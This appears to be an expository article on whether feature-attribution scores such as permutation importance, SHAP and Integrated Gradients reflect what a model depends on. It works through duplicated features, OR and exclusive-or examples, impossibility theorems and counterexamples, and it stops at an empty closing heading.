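# Do feature-attribution scores track what a model depends on? Evidence from proofs, ablation and stability tests

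## What attribution scores measure and what it means for a feature to matter

Feature attribution techniques give each input of a machine-learning model a number, called an attribution score, for how much that input contributed to the model's behaviour. The inputs are called features, and a feature may be a column in a table of patients, a pixel in an image or a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A score's magnitude is its absolute value. Well-known techniques include permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001; SHAP, which adapts an idea from 1950s game theory; and Integrated Gradients, from 2017. People use the scores to decide which features are worth collecting and to audit models too complicated to read directly.

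Readers usually take a large score to mean that a feature matters and a small score to mean that they can ignore it. Whether they are right depends partly on what "matters" means. A feature's functional importance is the change in the model's output or accuracy when the feature is removed or altered, and it has no definite value until we specify how to remove the feature. Most models cannot run with part of their input missing, so every method has to substitute something for the feature, change its value slightly, or train a new model. Much of the disagreement between methods comes from this choice.

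### Models, losses and levels of explanation

A model is a function $f$ that takes features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ and returns a prediction $f(x)$ of a target $y$, such as a price or the probability of a disease. A loss function $L(y, f(x))$ measures how wrong each prediction is. For numerical targets, the usual choice is squared error, $(y - f(x))^2$. Training searches for a function with a low average loss on a set of examples, and the model's risk is its expected loss over the population the examples come from. $X$ and $Y$ are the features and target of a random draw from that population, $X_j$ is the feature under study, and $X_{-j}$ is all the other features.

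*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes local methods, which explain one prediction, from global methods, which describe the whole model or the process that generated the data. The two can give different results without either being wrong. For example, a lender's model might refuse one applicant entirely because of a bankruptcy, even though bankruptcies are so rare that the bankruptcy column hardly affects the model's average accuracy.

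Global and local methods also tend to differ in whether they require the true values of the target. Most of the global methods defined below do, because they measure a rise in loss. The local ones use only the function $f$, so a model that predicts badly can have local scores as large as those of a model that predicts well.

### Scores built on the rise in error

To compute permutation importance, an analyst measures a trained model's performance on a dataset, shuffles one column at random, measures the performance again, and takes the average drop over several shuffles. That is the recipe in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the manual of a widely used Python library. As a difference in expected loss,

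$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where $\tilde X_j$ is the feature's value from some other, randomly chosen row. The model stays fixed, as do the target and the remaining features. In the manual's example, a linear model of diabetes data reaches an $R^2$ (the share of the target's variance that the model explains) of 0.356 on held-out rows, and shuffling the body-mass column costs it 0.176. The choice of performance measure matters too. Sex scores 0.056 on $R^2$, more than two standard deviations above zero, but does not clear that bar when the measure is percentage error.

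Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure reliance on a feature as the loss after shuffling divided by the loss before, instead of the difference between them. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling doubles the loss. Their definition also covers several features shuffled together as a block, which matters when features overlap.

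Shuffling cuts the feature loose from the target, which is the aim, but also from the other features, and the result can be an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. Conditional permutation avoids this by drawing the replacement from the values that are plausible given the rest of the row:

$$\tilde X_j \sim P(X_j \mid X_{-j}).$$

The formula for the score is otherwise the same, and the model again stays fixed. But computing the score requires an estimate of that conditional distribution. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes a common method, which is to predict the feature from the other features and shuffle only the residuals, the part that the prediction misses. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) notes that this method requires the residuals to be independent of the other features, which holds for jointly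 Gaussian data but not in general.

Drop-and-refit importance, also called leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, fills the gap with nothing at all. The analyst deletes the column and trains a second model, $f_{-j}$, on what remains:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

Here the training procedure stays fixed but the model changes, so the new model can rely instead on any available substitute features.

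A hybrid, permute-and-relearn importance, shuffles the column in the training data, trains a new model $f^{\pi,j}$ on the result and compares losses on ordinary, unshuffled inputs:

$$\mathrm{PRL}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f^{\pi,j}(X))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

The shuffled column carries no information, so the new model should not systematically rely on it. Hooker and Mentch (2019) explain in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling the column instead of deleting it gives both models the same number of inputs, which makes the statistical comparison between them fairer.

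Under squared error, conditional permutation and drop-and-refit measure nearly the same quantity. Du and colleagues prove that, for the best possible predictor, conditional permutation raises the loss exactly twice as much as dropping the feature and refitting. Both increases measure how much the best prediction still varies once the other features are known. Refitting replaces that prediction with its average given the other features, while permutation replaces it with a random draw from the same distribution. The factor of two arises because the squared distance between two independent draws is, on average, twice the squared distance from a draw to the mean.

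In their paper on *xplainfi*, a software package for feature-attribution scores, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things an analyst may be studying: one fitted model, a learning algorithm that would produce a somewhat different model from each new sample, or the best possible predictor for the population. Plain permutation importance naturally describes the fitted model. Refitting shifts the focus towards the algorithm or the population, so a feature can score zero with one method and high with the other without contradiction.

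### Scores for a single prediction

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In its use for models the players are features and the payoff is a prediction. Suppose $v(S)$ is the prediction one would make knowing only the features in a subset $S$. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is its average marginal contribution over all subsets of the others:

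$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The weight is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$ when all the features are put in random order. The scores of all features add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction when no feature values are known.

The formula leaves $v$ open, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard this as often the most consequential choice in the method. The marginal version holds the known features at their actual values and averages the model's output over the absent ones, drawn from the data without regard to the known ones:

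$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{-S})\big].$$

The conditional version draws the absent features only from cases compatible with the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The two versions generally give different scores for the same model and prediction unless the features are independent of one another. The model stays fixed in both.

SHAP is the family of methods that compute or approximate these values, since the exact sum runs over a number of subsets that doubles with each added feature. To get a global score from local ones, analysts often average magnitudes over $n$ rows:

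$$\text{mean absolute SHAP}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\phi_j(x^{(i)})\big|.$$

Burk and colleagues point out that the result is on the scale of the prediction, not the loss. A feature that changes predictions a lot scores high whether or not it makes them more accurate. A related method, SAGE, applies the Shapley formula to the model's loss, so it does measure accuracy.

For models with smooth outputs, such as neural networks, the cheapest score is the plain gradient,

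$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j},$$

the rate at which the prediction changes as the feature moves slightly from its present value. Saliency maps for images display its absolute value at each pixel. Nothing goes missing here and nothing takes its place. The other features stay at their actual values, and the score describes only the immediate surroundings of one input.

Integrated Gradients covers more ground. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features (an all-black image, say), and the method adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

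$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x; x') = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

All the features that differ from the baseline change together along the line. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

Occlusion is the most literal of the local methods. It swaps one feature (or a patch of an image) for its baseline value, keeps everything else, and records the change in output:

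$$\mathrm{Occ}_j = f(x) - f(x'_j, x_{-j}).$$

Sarpong and Commey use a small example to show how much attribution scores can depend on the baseline. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1, because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. We can extend their example to the remaining methods, whose scores differ from these even though all are calculated correctly. The plain gradient at $(1, 1)$ is 1 for both features. Occlusion with the zero baseline also gives both features 1, because setting either to zero makes the product zero, so the two scores add up to twice the change they are supposed to explain.

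### Five ways for a feature not to matter

"Does this feature matter?" can mean at least five different things. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes them by stating what would be true in each case if the feature did not matter, like a null hypothesis in statistics. The definitions concern the population, so they do not involve sampling error.

- Does the fitted function use the feature? It does not if $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every possible input $x$, that is, if changing $x_j$ alone never changes the output. Weaker versions require this only in a neighbourhood of one input, or only that the gradient be zero at one point.
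- Is the feature associated with the target? It is not if $X_j$ and $Y$ are statistically independent, so that knowing the feature by itself tells one nothing about the outcome.
- Does the feature add information beyond the others? It does not if $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ given $X_{-j}$.
- Does the best achievable error rise without it? It does not if $R^*_{-j} = R^*$, where $R^*$ is the lowest risk that any model in a chosen class can reach with all the features and $R^*_{-j}$ the lowest without feature $j$.
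- Does the feature cause the outcome? It does not if setting $X_j$ by intervention to one value or another leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged.

Whether a feature matters can depend on the definition used, even in ordinary situations. Suppose the features are two fair coins and the target is 1 when they land differently. Each coin alone is independent of the target, but together they determine it, so one coin is informative only when the other is known. Similarly, a suppressor variable has no association with the target but cancels noise in another feature. In a causal chain where $X$ changes $M$ and $M$ changes $Y$, $X$ is a cause of $Y$ but adds no information about $Y$ once $M$ is known. When an unrecorded factor drives both a feature and the outcome, the feature can predict the outcome well even though changing the feature would not affect the outcome.

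Whether removing a feature raises the lowest achievable error depends on the class of models and on the loss. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a target $y = x_1^2$ with a second feature $x_2 = x_1^2$. The second feature adds no information, since $x_1$ determines it, but a linear model cannot square its input, so removing $x_2$ raises the lowest error a linear model can achieve. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome, so removing a feature that affects only the outcome's spread does not raise the lowest achievable error.

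Some of these questions have the same answer under extra conditions. If an experimenter assigns the feature's values at random, the questions about association and causation have the same answer. If the model class is rich enough, and only the true probability distribution of the outcome minimises the loss, then a feature adds information exactly when it lowers the best achievable error. If the target is an exact and sufficiently regular function of the features, and none of them is determined by the rest, then that function uses a feature exactly when the feature adds information. This last equivalence fails if the target is noisy or a column is duplicated.

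The same distinctions underlie rival definitions of algorithmic fairness, and a model can satisfy one definition while violating another. Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be independent of a protected attribute such as race. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute not change the distribution of the predictions.

Most of these methods correspond to an item on this list. With ideal models, drop-and-refit importance is zero exactly when dropping the feature does not raise the best achievable error. Gradients describe the fitted function at a point, and Integrated Gradients describes it along a path. Permutation importance also describes the fitted function, but only at the inputs that shuffling produces and only where the loss changes. A Shapley value has no fixed place on the list because its meaning depends on the choice of $v$. More generally,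 Ewald and colleagues state that no single score can give insight into more than one type of association at a time.

### One feature and its exact copy

Suppose the target is $y = x_1$, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is squared error. Model A predicts $x_1$, and Model B predicts $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. Because the two columns never differ, the models make identical predictions with zero loss on every row of real data.

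For linear models permutation importance has a closed form. Write $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$ and call the model's error on a row $e = y - f(x)$. Replacing $x_j$ by a value $\tilde x_j$ from another row turns that error into $e + \beta_j(x_j - \tilde x_j)$. Squaring and taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] + 2\beta_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(e, x_j) + \beta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x_j - \tilde x_j)^2\big].$$

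The first term is the original loss, so it drops out of the difference. The covariance in the middle is zero whenever the model is a least-squares fit, since such a fit leaves errors uncorrelated with every feature. The last expectation is the average squared gap between two independent draws, which is twice the variance. Hence

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = 2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j).$$

Hooker and Mentch prove the finite-sample form of this identity. The least-squares condition limits where the identity holds. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) describes linear models that have the same coefficient of 0.5 on a feature but differ in how much they rely on it, as measured by shuffling. Models A and B make no errors, so the middle term is zero and the identity applies to them.

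Model A has coefficients 1 and 0, which gives scores of 2 and 0. Model B has coefficients ½ and ½, which gives 2 × ¼ = 0.5 for each feature. Shuffling both of B's columns with the same permutation gives each row a matching pair from another row. The prediction becomes a random draw $\tilde x$ with no relation to $y$, and the expected squared error is 2. The separate scores add up to 1, half of this, because squared error grows with the square of the change in the prediction, and shuffling one column changes only half of the prediction.

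Refitting gives each feature a score of 0, because a new model trained on only the other feature still predicts perfectly. If we delete both features, the best a new model can do is predict the mean of $y$, and its error is then the variance of $y$, which is 1. Conditional permutation also gives each feature a score of 0, because each feature's value is fixed by the other's, so permuting it changes nothing.

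| Score | Model A: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Model B: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Both features at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| Drop-and-refit | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Permute-and-relearn | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | – |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 0.80, 0 | 0.40, 0.40 | – |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40 | – |

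The SHAP rows follow from the definitions, assuming normally distributed features with an average absolute value of about 0.80. In the marginal version, a linear model's Shapley value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, so only $x_1$ gets credit in model A. In the conditional version, either column is enough to determine the prediction, so the feature that comes first in the random ordering gets all the credit. Each feature comes first half the time, so the two share the credit equally. Conditional SHAP therefore treats A and B alike, as one might want for two models that never disagree on real data, but it credits $x_2$ in model A, which does not use $x_2$. Marginal SHAP distinguishes the models, but only by evaluating them on rows in which a feature and its copy differ, which never occur in real data.

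Any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions. For example, a model with weights 3 and −2 makes exactly the same predictions as A and B, but its permutation importances are 18 and 8.

Measures defined on the population, without a fitted model, also give different values for the same feature. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines three such measures as differences in best achievable risk. For $x_1$ in this example, the gain is 1 when it is the only feature, 0 when it is added to $x_2$, and ½ when the two gains are combined in a Shapley average.

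The fitted function in model A uses $x_1$ but not $x_2$, while the one in model B uses both. Both features are associated with the target, but each adds no information about it once the other is known, so removing either one alone does not raise the best achievable error. We cannot determine causation from the data. If $y$ responds to $x_1$ and $x_2$ is a second readout of $x_1$, changing $x_2$ would not change $y$, but the data would look the same if the roles were reversed.

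Near-copies of a feature behave much like exact copies. Raskutti and colleagues simulated data in which each relevant feature had a highly correlated partner and the true response averaged the two. Permutation importance and Integrated Gradients gave both features in each pair high scores. Drop-and-refit scored them all so low that, with 500 rows, their scores were hard to tell from estimation noise on the twelve features unrelated to the response.

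Du and colleagues argue that whether zero is the right score for a copied feature depends on what the score is used for. Zero is right for someone deciding whether to pay for measuring $x_2$ as well as $x_1$, since the second measurement adds no information. It would mislead someone who already uses model B and needs to know what happens if the instrument behind $x_2$ fails. If that instrument starts returning values from the wrong rows, B's expected squared error rises from 0 to 0.5. The drop-and-refit score of 0 shows only that retraining on $x_1$ would bring the error back to 0. For describing where the predictive signal is, Du and colleagues propose a third score, which gives both columns the full value of 1 because each carries the whole signal. They warn that this score is not evidence that the model needs both.

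## Proofs and counterexamples about high and low scores

A feature's Shapley value can be higher or lower than the effect of removing that feature, as two functions of two binary inputs show. Let the input be (1, 1), let 0 stand for an absent feature, and let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in $S$ stay at 1 and the others are set to 0.

### OR and exclusive-or

OR returns 1 if at least one input is 1. So $v(\emptyset) = 0$, and $v$ is 1 for every other subset. Two features can come in two orders, each with weight ½, which gives

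$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big] = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12.$$

The second feature also gets ½. Yet changing either input alone from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough.

Exclusive-or returns 1 if the inputs differ. Now $v(\emptyset) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 1$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 0$, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(0-1) = 0.$$

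Both Shapley values are 0, but changing either input alone flips the output from 0 to 1.

| Function at (1, 1) | Shapley value of each feature | Output after removing one | Output after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR (output 1) | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or (output 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For OR, a feature contributes 1 when it comes first in the order and 0 when it comes second. The average of ½ does not show that the two features are redundant. For exclusive-or, a feature contributes +1 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, so its average is 0.

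Any formula gives the same scores as the Shapley value for these two functions if its scores add up to the total change from the baseline and interchangeable features get equal scores. The total change is 1 for OR and 0 for exclusive-or, so each feature must score ½ for OR and 0 for exclusive-or. Integrated Gradients gives these scores on smooth versions of the two functions. For $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, which agrees with OR on binary inputs, the gradient for $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0 along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and averages ½. For $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, which agrees with exclusive-or, it falls from 1 to −1 and averages 0. The plain gradients at (1, 1) are 0 for OR and −1 for exclusive-or. They match the effect of removing one feature, but they do not add up to the total change.

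The Shapley value always gives a score of 0 to a feature that never changes $v$. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a feature that does change $v$ can also score 0, because its effects can cancel out, and that the same holds for Integrated Gradients.

The exclusive-or result also depends on the baseline. If we average over four equally likely inputs instead of setting absent features to 0, each feature's Shapley value at (1, 1) becomes −¼. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that a method whose scores must add up to a required total needs a baseline. Suppose the scores had to add up to the output itself, and features that the function ignores had to get 0. A function that always returns 5 ignores every feature, so all its scores would be 0 and could not add up to 5.

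### When scores do no better than guessing

Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility criteria of cancer trials, and concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this as an example of an inference that the scores do not support in general.

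Their theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X).$$

A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the score it would give if that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the usual marginal version of SHAP have both properties.

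The task is to infer from the scores at one input $x$ how the model responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ and the other features stay put. There are two candidate responses, $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$; for example, the output may rise with the feature or fall. Let $\mathcal F^{(0)}$ and $\mathcal F^{(1)}$ be the sets of models that respond in these two ways. A test $h$ takes the scores and returns the probability with which the user rejects $g^{(0)}$. Its quality has two parts:

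$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal F^{(0)}}\big[1 - h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal F^{(1)}} h(\Phi(f,\mu,x)).$$

Specificity is the chance of keeping $g^{(0)}$ when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when $g^{(1)}$ is true. The infimum means that a test has to work even for the least favourable model in each set. A user who ignores the scores and rejects with a fixed probability $t$ achieves a specificity of $1-t$ and a sensitivity of $t$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no test based on a complete and linear method can beat this trade-off:

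$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

The theorem has two conditions. First, the baseline distribution must put some weight outside the neighbourhood of $x_j$, as an all-zero baseline or a training set normally does. Second, the model class must contain functions that match $g^{(0)}$ or $g^{(1)}$ inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

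The proof uses models that depend on feature $j$ alone. Linearity reduces such a model to a problem with one feature, and completeness then fixes that feature's score at $f(x_j) - \mathbb{E}f(X_j)$, where the average is over the baseline. All other features get 0. The score does not depend on whether the function is rising or falling at $x_j$, and reshaping the function outside the neighbourhood of $x_j$ can shift the average to any value.

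Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1 and the neighbourhood runs from 0.9 to 1.1. One model is $f(t) = t$. Another rises from 0 to 1.1 as $t$ goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls with slope −1, so it also equals 1 at $t = 1$. Both models give the feature a score of $f(1) - f(0) = 1$, but within the neighbourhood, raising the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A test that uses only the score therefore rejects with the same probability $p$ for both models, so its specificity is at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$.

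Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical tasks. In algorithmic recourse, a user wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, such as a credit score, to get a better decision. In spurious-feature detection, the user wants to know whether the model's output responds at all to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing at either task. The plain gradient perfectly separates models that are sensitive to a feature from models that are nearly insensitive to it, if the neighbourhood is small enough. Completeness contributes to the other methods' failure because it ties their scores to what the model does at distant baseline points.

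Bilodeau and colleagues use a calculation and an experiment to answer the objection that the infimum lets a few contrived models decide the result. The calculation uses models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, a class too simple for the theorem to apply. For a range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear score at $x = 1$ still disagrees with the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of these models.

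The experiment used five tables of data (on wine, credit approval, chess endings, proteins and abalone) and three standard image collections, with ten small neural networks trained on each dataset. To establish the right answers, each network was evaluated on 20 test examples at 20 values of a feature, spread over 10% of its range in either direction. The experiment then measured how well the scores predicted the result at 40 thresholds. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables but also failed on many of them. On images, every method was close to guessing.

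These experiments test only whether the scores predict the effect of a modest change in one feature. A SHAP value compares the input with typical inputs, and it could describe that comparison well even if it predicts the effect of such a change poorly. The image results are also hard to interpret because each feature was a single pixel and no method predicted the effects of changing one.

If the question is how the model responds to a change, the most direct approach is to make the change and look. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that evaluates the model at $n$ random values of the feature in the neighbourhood and checks whether the output moves. If the model's slope never exceeds $L$, it cannot confine a change of size $\varepsilon$ to an arbitrarily narrow spike, so random values will eventually hit it. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

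$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

With a maximum slope of 1, a neighbourhood of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, five direct evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. Complete and linear methods remain no better than guessing even with this limit on the slope. But the number of direct evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations.

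### A score of zero on every row of data

The theorem concerns the scores for one prediction, but researchers often average the magnitudes of SHAP values over a whole dataset and focus on the features with the highest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, list examples, including a study of physiological age that selected 20 of 48 variables and one of wastewater treatment that selected 4 of 32. They investigated whether a feature whose average is zero can be safely discarded, meaning that any two data points that agree on all the other features get the same output.

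Bhattacharjee and colleagues' counterexample has two features, and all the data lie on a ring in the plane. The function varies with both features along the ring, yet the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point on it. When marginal SHAP fills in an absent feature from another row, the combination often falls off the ring, where there are no data. The function can take any values there, and the researchers chose values that cancel feature 1's effect in the SHAP calculation. They found these values with a linear program, which is possible because SHAP values are linear in the function's values.

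Four data points are enough to reproduce the effect by hand. Let the data be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally likely, and let the model be

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2).$$

In these data $x_2$ is 0 whenever $x_1$ is not, so the output equals $x_1$ on every row. At (1, 0), the full prediction is 1, and the average prediction is 0. If only $x_2 = 0$ is known, the average over the values of $x_1$ is also 0. If only $x_1 = 1$ is known, the value of $x_2$ is 0 half the time, with an output of 1, and ±1 otherwise, with an output of −3, so the average is −1. Hence

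$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(-1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12\big(1-(-1)\big) = 1.$$

The calculation for (−1, 0) is the same with the signs reversed, and both scores are 0 at the other two points. Feature 1 therefore scores 0 on every row even though it equals the output. Only feature 2 has nonzero scores, and it adds no information about the output once feature 1 is known.

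Bhattacharjee and colleagues fix this by shuffling every column of the data independently before computing the scores. Shuffling keeps each feature's distribution but produces every combination of feature values, a set they call the extended support. In the four-point example, it adds rows such as (1, 1), where feature 1 has a SHAP value of −2. The average magnitude of feature 1's SHAP values over the shuffled data is 0.5.

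They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support exactly when the function does not depend on the feature anywhere on it. With two features the proof is short. Write $h(x_1)$ for the average output when only $x_1$ is known. If $\phi_1$ is zero at every combination of values, the definition of the Shapley value rearranges to

$$f(x_1,x_2) = (\text{a function of } x_2) - h(x_1).$$

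Averaging both sides over $x_2$ gives $h(x_1) = \text{constant} - h(x_1)$, so $h$ is constant and $f$ depends only on $x_2$. The averaging step requires the equation to hold for every pair of values of the two features, so zeros on the ring are not enough. The general proof is similar but requires more algebra.

An exact zero is rare in practice, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give a bound for small scores. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and the average magnitude for feature $i$, computed on shuffled data throughout, is at most $\epsilon$. Then some function $g$ that does not use feature $i$ satisfies

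$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X^*) - g(X^*))^2\big] < d^2\epsilon,$$

where $X^*$ is a random shuffled row. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular algorithm for approximating SHAP values. It holds whether or not the approximation is accurate.

The factor $d^2$ makes the bound weak when there are many features. Always predicting ½ gives a squared difference of at most 0.25 from any such function, so with ten features the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.0025. The error is also averaged over shuffled rows, of which the real rows may be a tiny fraction. If one continuous feature is a copy of another, shuffled rows almost never resemble real ones, and $g$ could be badly wrong on the real data without affecting the average.

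The guarantee also applies only to low scores. In the four-point example, feature 2 also scores 0.5 after shuffling, even though it is unnecessary on the real data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that there are better methods for discarding features, and offer the repair to people who already use SHAP to do so.

### Relevance defined by logic

The ring example works because its features depend on each other. But João Marques-Silva and his collaborators construct misleading scores even with independent, uniformly distributed features. With such features, marginal and conditional SHAP are identical and every combination of values occurs.

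Relevance here is defined through sufficient sets. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. For numerical outputs, the prediction only has to stay within a chosen tolerance. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. At the input (1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets for OR are {1} and {2}, and the only one for exclusive-or is {1, 2}, so both features are relevant for both functions.

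Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give an example with two binary features and an adjustable number $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the function is:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Consider the prediction at (1, 1). Fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1, so {1} is the only minimal sufficient set, and feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0 when nothing is known, 1 when $x_1 = 1$ is known, and 2 when $x_2 = 1$ is known. So

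$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-2) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(2-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 1.$$

The relevant feature, $x_1$, gets a SHAP value of 0, and the irrelevant one, $x_2$, gets all the attribution. This definition of relevance is open to dispute, since a SHAP value measures how knowing a feature shifts the expected output, and learning that $x_2 = 1$ does shift it when $x_1$ is unknown. But removal agrees with the logical definition here, because changing $x_1$ to 0 moves the output from 1 to 3, while changing $x_2$ to 0 leaves it at 1.

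The outputs in this table are chosen to produce the cancellation, and earlier examples from the group had been criticized as artificial. Létoffé and colleagues therefore prove that similar cases exist among classifiers whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. For every number of features from four up, some classifier and input give an irrelevant feature the score with the largest magnitude. For every even number from four up, some classifier and input give a relevant feature a score of 0 and an irrelevant feature a nonzero score. They also reproduce the table's scores with continuous functions of two real-valued features whose slope is limited, and with functions that can be differentiated any number of times, so smoothness does not rule the problem out. All of these are existence proofs, and none of the constructed functions is a model trained on data.

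### A positive score for a feature that adds nothing

High scores for redundant features do not require an unusual function. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, use a chain in which each variable is the previous one plus independent noise:

$$X_2 = X_1 + \gamma, \qquad X_3 = X_2 + \delta, \qquad Y = X_3 + \varepsilon.$$

Let $X_1$ and the three noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of $Y$ is then 4, which is the expected squared error of the best prediction when no feature is known. Knowing $X_1$ lowers it to 3, knowing $X_2$ lowers it to 2 and knowing $X_3$ lowers it to 1. When several features are known, only the last one in the chain matters. If $v(S)$ is the reduction in error, the features contribute as follows in each order:

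| Order | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/6 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

$X_2$ gets nearly half the score of $X_3$, although neither $X_1$ nor $X_2$ improves the prediction once $X_3$ is known. As with OR, the average includes orders in which $X_2$ comes before its substitute. The result depends on $v$. The best model here is $f(x) = x_3$, and marginal SHAP applied to its predictions would give $X_1$ and $X_2$ zero.

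Zheng and Raskutti propose taking the minimum contribution over all subsets instead of the average. In the chain, the minimum is 0 for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 1 for $X_3$. They prove that the minimum is 0 exactly when the feature adds nothing to the full set of other features, as long as a feature that is useless given some set of features stays useless when the set grows. Exclusive-or breaks this condition. In the earlier example with two fair coins, each coin is useless alone, so the minimum is 0 for both. Taking the minimum corrects the redundancy error, but here it would discard two features that together determine the target. Zheng and Raskutti exclude such cases by assuming no accidental independence of this kind in the data.

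### How far the worst cases reach

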